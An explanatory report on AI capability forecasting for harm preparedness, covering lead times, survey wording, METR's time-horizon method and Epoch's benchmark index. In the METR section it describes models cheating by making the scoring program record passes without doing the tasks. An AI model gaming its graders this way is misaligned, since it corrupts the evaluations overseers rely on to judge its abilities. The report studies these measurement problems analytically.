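# Forecasting AI Capabilities to Prepare for Harm: What the Forecasts Can and Cannot Tell Us

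## What a capability forecast says and why people preparing for harm want one

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at some later date, and how likely that is. Research institutes, governments, AI companies and panels of forecasters all produce such estimates. Most concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Investors use these forecasts to decide where to put money. People preparing for harm use them more narrowly, to compare the date when a capability is expected with a date in their own plans.

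Suppose a health ministry runs its hospital networks on old software that will take two years to replace. Its security staff want to know whether, before then, an AI system will be able to break into the old networks on the instructions of someone with no expertise. If that is very unlikely, the ministry can keep to its schedule, but if it is likely, the ministry needs interim measures, such as taking some systems offline or paying for a quicker but worse replacement.

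The two years are the ministry's lead time, the time a protective measure takes from decision to working order. Real lead times can be longer. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, plans to have a national cyber defence built on AI agents running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. But in June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that they expect AI to transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

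The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A forecast is useful if it lets someone act on where capability is heading before there is evidence of harm. It also affects which measures are worth starting. The textbook chapter *Forecasting* points out that a forecast of five years favours safety measures that people can put in place quickly, while a forecast of fifty would leave time for long theoretical research.

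### Basic terms

A capability is what an AI system can do when set up and prompted well, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model that refuses requests for attack code may still be able to write it for an attacker who gets around the refusal. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra computing or light further training. Testers who do this badly will miss things the model can do, which is the dangerous kind of error for the health ministry. The problem has grown because, as Bengio and colleagues note, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of what a model can do.

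A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer usually runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall it after its release. The ministry has two dates to worry about: when a frontier model can break into its networks, and when a model that capable is running on a criminal's own machine.

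Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. Forecasters like it because its growth depends on hardware prices and investment, which outsiders can follow. But it is a crude guide to what a model can do, since two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in their abilities.

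A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not show that the models were below a threshold. Their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although none of the developers had shown that the models would do so.

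### The four parts of a dated forecast

Anyone who puts a date on a capability has to settle four things, whether they write them down or not:

- A target, which is what the system must be able to do. For the ministry: enter a hospital network like its own, on the instructions of a person without expertise.
- A measure, which is a way to observe how close systems have come. The ministry could build test copies of its network and count how many of them an AI system enters.
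- A quantity along which to track progress. Usually this is calendar time, but it can be computing or money. A forecast that a model with ten times today's training compute will manage the task still needs a second estimate, of when somebody will train such a model.
- A rule for when the target counts as reached, for instance entry into half of the copies within a day, with the best elicitation the testers can manage.

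The Five Eyes statement lacks most of this. The agencies forecast that frontier models will exceed the industry's current expectations and fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence within months. They do not say which expectations they mean or how to measure the excess, and "months" could mean three or thirty. In 2028 one reader could hold that the forecast came true in 2026 and another that it had yet to come true, and no observation would show who was right. The statement is meant to prompt leaders of organisations to act, and its vagueness may do no harm for that purpose. But the ministry cannot set a schedule by it, and because nobody can score it later, it will not help the ministry judge how far to trust the next warning.

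*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI performed on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends persist, the researchers expect frontier models to complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality with 88% to 97% success by 2030. The forecast specifies the tasks, graders, pass mark and date, so someone could repeat the grading in 2030 and compare the results.

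Even this forecast leaves room for interpretation. The word "most" is imprecise, and the forecast applies only if the trend persists. If success in 2030 turned out to be 80%, the researchers could fairly reply that the trend had not persisted. A test in 2030 would therefore check whether the trend held, and a planner who drops the "if" is assuming, without noticing, that it will. The date also depends on the pass mark, since models would reach the same success rate later under a stricter standard than "minimally sufficient".

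The rule for when a capability counts as "reached" can be explicit and still hard to apply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, partly about when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once a top laboratory could have built a system for it within a year of deciding to, even if no laboratory chose to. That rule is sensible for someone preparing against a well-funded attacker, because a task can count as feasible before any public demonstration. But a task can also be feasible for years without anyone being able to prove it, and the forecast can't be scored clearly unless a laboratory tries.

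### Capability, deployment and change in society

Many people who disagree publicly about AI dates are forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three. The first is capability, which arrives as soon as a system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. The second is deployment, which comes when people have worked the capability into widely used products or workflows. The third is change in society, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states become large enough to measure.

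The gaps between a capability, its adoption and its effects can be long. Productivity rose across whole sectors only two to four decades after American factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI. They still think the distinction explains a good deal. For example, a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

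Which forecast target matters depends on the harm. A ministry of labour can rely on deployment and employment figures, because the harm it fears comes through wide use. The health ministry needs to track capability itself, because a single group of attackers with a capable system could cause harm without any earlier sign in national statistics. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that safety and security measures should follow capability, while labour and education policy can follow economic change. They add that systems well short of AGI may already be dangerous in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. The health ministry therefore needs forecasts of dangerous capabilities rather than a date for AGI, however accurate that date is.

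The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades, even when every version asks only about capability. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. They asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called full automation of labour, and that combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. In both cases they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Read literally, the answers are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task in the economy can also do every occupation, and full automation should therefore come no later.

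Grace and colleagues, who also found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, say they do not know what explains it, but they suggest some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of the hard cases. Some may also have counted physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instruction.

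The RAND review, which language models drafted and researchers checked, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's wording excludes deployment. The format of a question can matter as much as its definition. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave an answer 17 years away. For those who instead gave a probability for each of several fixed years, the chance reached 50% only after 34 years.

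Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the next round of the survey, with answers from December 2024, the two dates for a 50% chance were 2042 and 2098. Both were earlier than in the previous round, but they were still 56 years apart. Quoting either date without its definition leaves out most of the information. A planner who has to guard against an early arrival would start from the dates for a 10% chance, which in the 2023 survey were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart.

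### The race between capability and defence

The health ministry needs to know whether attackers will get an AI system that can break into the old networks before the new ones are working. It does not need to know when AI will be able to do everything. Call the date attackers get such a system *A* and the date the new networks are working *D*. If *D* comes first, the ministry is ready in time, at least until attackers try a stronger system on the new networks. If *A* comes first, the harm is possible between *A* and *D*, while the defence is not yet in place. A negative trajectory is a path on which harmful capability arrives before the defence against it.

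A forecast can be badly wrong and do no harm. If the forecaster says 2035 and the true date is 2045, the ministry's two-year project finishes well before both. But an error of six months around 2028 could matter a great deal. The ministry wants to know the probability that *A* falls before *D*, which depends on its own lead time as much as on AI. AI also affects both dates, since it can help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and the Five Eyes agencies expect it to improve cyber defence over time. It is still unclear whether AI will help the ministry before it helps the attackers, and the ministry can't learn this from a general capability forecast.

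Bengio and colleagues consider three paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, for instance because of a shortage of data or energy. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Faster progress could make a project late that would otherwise have finished in time. A probability alone is little help in deciding how to respond because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. The ministry would learn more from two estimates, one with the replacement on its present schedule and one with the most exposed systems offline by next spring.

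A forecast of harm combines guesses about capability, about who will misuse it and about how well defences will hold into a single probability. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave 70%. The question specifies the deaths, damage and date, though people could still disagree about which events count as "AI-driven". The ministry cannot work out from these figures how much of the risk concerns hospitals.

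Forecasters who want usable pieces estimate each one separately, using five main methods. Measurement establishes what present systems can do, which gives a starting point for estimating the remaining distance. Trend methods plot past measurements against time and extend the line. Input methods estimate capability from the computing, money and better algorithms that will go into future models. Feedback models account for the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Judgement relies on people who know the field, or who forecast well, to weigh everything the other methods leave out, as the institute's panel did in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

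## Measuring capability by the length of tasks a model can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measurement of present AI systems. It gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human takes. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The health ministry learns very little from a model's rise from 60% to 75% on a coding test, but it can at least picture a move from half-hour tasks to five-hour tasks.

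### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, and the one it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus describes one of the long tasks, which is to write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and METR recorded a human time of 23 hours 37 minutes.

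To get these times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. Typically, about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of all n times), so that one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

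The model then attempts the same tasks through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. METR picks the scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six to eight times on each task in the main set. Every run either passes or fails.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of human length *t* is

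$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

which is a logistic (S-shaped) curve when plotted against the logarithm of *t*. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At *p* = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, *β*, sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2 to the power *β*. A model with a high *β* completes nearly all tasks up to some length and few longer ones, while a model with a low *β* occasionally fails short tasks and occasionally completes very long ones.

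To calculate the 95% confidence interval, METR randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs many times, refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks the suite includes.

### Reliability and the 50% mark

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon on METR's first suite of 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. At *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which gives a *β* of about 0.58. For 95% success the bracket is 1/19, and the formula gives roughly two minutes, though this is an extrapolation from the curve rather than a measurement.

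Taken at face value, this is bad news for anyone who wants to rely on the model, and it fits an objection by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. When METR's chart for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, caused alarm online, Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that reliability is the main problem with generative AI, and that models could still improve a lot on the same tasks at 80% or 95%.

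METR's staff agree with much of this. In a METR note on the method's limits, one of its main authors writes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%. But the existing data can't show how models perform at such rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

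Even the 80% figure is less informative than it looks. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quoted METR's values for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same first suite as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. From these, the formula gives a 95% horizon of nearly four minutes. So Opus 4.5 would have twice GPT-5's horizon at 50%, about the same horizon at 80%, and half the horizon at 95%. Opus 4.5 may have been less dependable on easy work, but the curve could produce this pattern even if it wasn't. Because the curve has only two parameters, extra successes on very long tasks flatten all of it, which lowers the implied horizon at high success rates.

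METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests the strength of this effect by taking the results of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. This happened because a few odd failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The two-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

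The analyst also found that a single *β* shared by all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate *β* for each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. But with a shared *β*, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so an 80% chart is the 50% chart moved down and adds no information about reliability.

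Marcus is right that the 50% chart does not show reliable performance, and METR has no good chart that does. But the progress may still be real. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, though they grew at a similar rate. If that holds, models will reach a given task length at 80% reliability a little over two doubling times after they reach it at 50%.

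How much reliability matters also depends on who is using the model. A health ministry that wants an AI system to repair its networks has little use for one that succeeds half the time, unless someone checks every result. A criminal who can see whether a break-in worked can simply try again. But retrying helps only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With unlimited retries, it would therefore finish about two-thirds of such tasks. The criminal could also attack other hospitals, and a 50% success rate across many hospitals would be a disaster.

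### Common misreadings

METR's staff have written at length about what a horizon does not mean, since people keep getting it wrong. Their main points are these:

- A horizon is not how long an AI system can work alone. It is the time the task takes a person, and when AI agents succeed they are usually several times faster.
- A two-hour horizon does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. With the same method, METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.
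- The person in the comparison is a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon is less than an experienced employee's working day.
- A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is one where each step depends on what came before, as in debugging a complex system.
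- Nobody can safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation either, because the failures that remain may take more human work to sort out.
- A model whose horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best is not clearly better, given the size of the errors.

The meaning of a very long horizon is also unsettled. Most human projects that last months involve other people, but METR's tasks are self-contained. It would be unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who talks to a manager every week or one who works with no feedback.

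### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has changed its tasks and corrected its statistics since 2025, so time horizons from different dates fall into three sets and are not directly comparable.

- First suite, 2025. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. Later measurements gave OpenAI's o3 92 minutes, GPT-5 137 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 289 minutes, with an interval for Opus 4.5 from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
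- Second suite, before the correction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-4 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes.
- Second suite, after the correction of 3 March 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists GPT-4 at 4 minutes, OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes, GPT-5 at 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval for Opus 4.6 from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

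For older models, the intervals typically extend a factor of about two in each direction.

The correction removed a term in the fitting procedure that penalised large values of *β* and so made every curve too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had made strong models' horizons too long, while making weak models' horizons too short. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

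The change of task suite in January had shifted some models' horizons much more. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed, but METR had revised its tasks, increasing the number that were eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and had switched to different testing software.

The rise from minutes to many hours over the whole series is far larger than any of these adjustments, but neighbouring models are harder to rank. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the two estimates alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable. METR notes, though, that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

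### Where the method breaks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. Lee attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to this shortage of long tasks, since the model solved some of the hardest ones, leaving little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. By then, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass so many of the tasks that the suite barely distinguishes between them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

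The upper end of an interval matters most to someone preparing for harm, but that is the end the suite can't estimate precisely. Opus 4.6's horizon might have been anywhere from five hours to more than a working week.

The data on human times is weak too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and rely on an expert's estimate instead, and METR's staff say that this is true of most of the longer tasks. METR's analysis of modelling assumptions suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, so these errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models rather than simply cancelling out. A rough adjustment for this cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although the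 analyst warns against putting much weight on it.

Another of METR's choices, ignoring failed human attempts, makes the horizons shorter. METR ignores them on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026) counted those attempts in a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. The same analysis found that a systematic error in human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole series together. But METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the human times for long tasks more than for short ones.

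METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. But because five tasks can change the horizon by several hours, a different set of equally sensible tasks could have given a quite different result.

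Developers can shift the result without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the first suite had only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' horizons, so one or two extra successes noticeably changed a model's result. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train their models for anyway, so the horizon may rise faster than ability at work that models aren't trained for. This is less reassuring for the health ministry than for most people, because breaking into computers is one of the skills models are trained in.

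Marcus, writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, made the more basic objection that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is. Nguyen and Fithian tested a similar claim. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models had solved it, then compared that with its human time. The two correlate well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of this flat range lies between GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes and o1's of 40, so the improvement from one to the other was smaller than it looks on the chart.

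Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or become dangerous. He objects that the sample of people is small and biased and that the tasks are unlike real work. METR acknowledges several of the differences he lists: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and very few tasks punish a mistake. The lack of punishment matters for break-ins, where a clumsy first attempt can alert the defenders. Results from real work suggest that the gap between test tasks and real work is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. Still, "almost nothing" seems too strong, because a model that completes many-hour cybersecurity exercises can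 do something that a model limited to four-minute ones can't, even if neither task length carries over to attacks on a hospital network.

Cheating is harder to deal with than any of these problems. A model can sometimes get the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR then has to decide whether to count a cheated run as a failure, exclude it or count it as a success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR measured in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust. The lowest would put the model slightly behind Opus 4.6, while the highest is at least nine times the length of any task in the suite.

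No rule for scoring cheated runs fully solves this problem. Counting them as failures ignores that the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, and dropping them may remove the tasks that were hardest for it. It also isn't obvious that the ministry should count cheating against a model, since an attacker doesn't care whether a way in is the intended one.

### Newer measurements

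METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

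The longer tasks should ease the suite's shortage of long tasks, but they may worsen the shortage of measured human times. Newsroom America describes the new lengths as estimates, and paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive.

METR has also tried measures that don't depend on whether a model passes or fails a task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human labour would achieve the same improvement. With less than that to spend, the agent achieves more than people would. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5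 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Those gains are small, but the contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published ten days after the November update, is a pilot that measures people and AI working together. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program for further training of a model) run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design needs no estimate of how long the task would take an unaided person, and it can still measure improvement as models get better. But it compares two models on a single task, so it can't show how much faster either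 makes a researcher than working without AI.

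## Combining many benchmarks, and what the public record leaves out

Nearly all tests of AI run out of hard tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI systems, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Forecasters want longer records, but a harder new test can't extend the record backwards, because most 2023 models would score close to zero on today's hardest tests.

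### How benchmarks wear out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Most of the rise happened in about half a year. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, reached 88%.

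The 5% and the 97.6% come from different sets of problems. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the early scores were probably a little too low. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

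Errors did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects that many developers used as their main test of coding ability. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tests affected at least 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved everything correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, and a model that scored well above that might have been remembering the expected solutions.

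The usual remedy is to replace saturated tests, but new scores then can't be compared with old ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its combined index twice within about a week in September 2026, removing a saturated science test and adding new tests. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 before the revisions. The lead was 57 to 55 after the first revision, and the two models were tied at 53 after the second. Neither model had changed, so comparing the old 66 with the new 53 would give the false impression that AI was getting worse.

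### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as it estimates how capable each model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

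where *σ* is the same logistic function that METR fits to its results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep if the problems are all about equally hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones.

Unlike METR, Ho and colleagues don't need to know how long tasks take humans. They infer difficulty from the models' scores alone, without using dates or training compute.

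Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark in 2023, a new model scores 50% on a hard one in 2026, and neither model was tested on the other's benchmark. These two scores alone can't show which model is better. But two models from the years in between, A and B, were tested on both benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| A | 88% | 12% |
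| B | 95% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

We can fix the scale by giving the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Solving the formula for capability then gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a score of *p* on that benchmark, which is 0 for the old model, about 2 for A and about 3 for B. On the hard benchmark, the same expression gives about −2 for A and −1 for B. B is one unit above A on both benchmarks, so the hard benchmark's slope is also about 1, and its difficulty must be about 4. The new model scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is about 4 too. The formula also gives the missing scores, 2% for the old model on the hard benchmark and 98% for the new model on the easy one.

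This chain is sensitive to small changes in scores on a nearly saturated benchmark. If B had scored 97% on the easy benchmark instead of 95%, its capability would come out at 3.5 and the new model's at about 5, widening the gap between the old and new models by a quarter. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates the same effect on Epoch's data with a simplified model. A score of 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath locates an AI model on the index to within 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% locates it only to within 4.

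In the real calculation, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and chose the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They suspect that the calculation overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet.

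### The index from GPT-4 to the present

Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point difference is as impressive at the top of the scale as at the bottom. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 139 and GPT-5 mini on its medium setting at 142. By its figures, GPT-5 nano solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers, while GPT-5 mini solved 19% of them and 78% of the problems in a mock school mathematics competition.

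In the table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores 142.7 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.5. Epoch later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

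A single new record means little. Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the 90% interval around each score is about six points wide. The 36-point rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5 is well outside the error, even though GPT-4's interval is wider (120.8 to 130.1).

Values from different editions also can't be compared directly. Epoch fits all models together, so new data can change the value of a model that nobody has retested. In November 2026 it also switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest values. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch's data, lists GPT-4 at 122 and the frontier at 174, apparently from a later edition than the September table. Subtracting GPT-4's September value from 174 gives a rise of 48 points, but the rise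 using only Globaia's figures is 52.

The more basic objection is that no single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues accept this, but find that their number works surprisingly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

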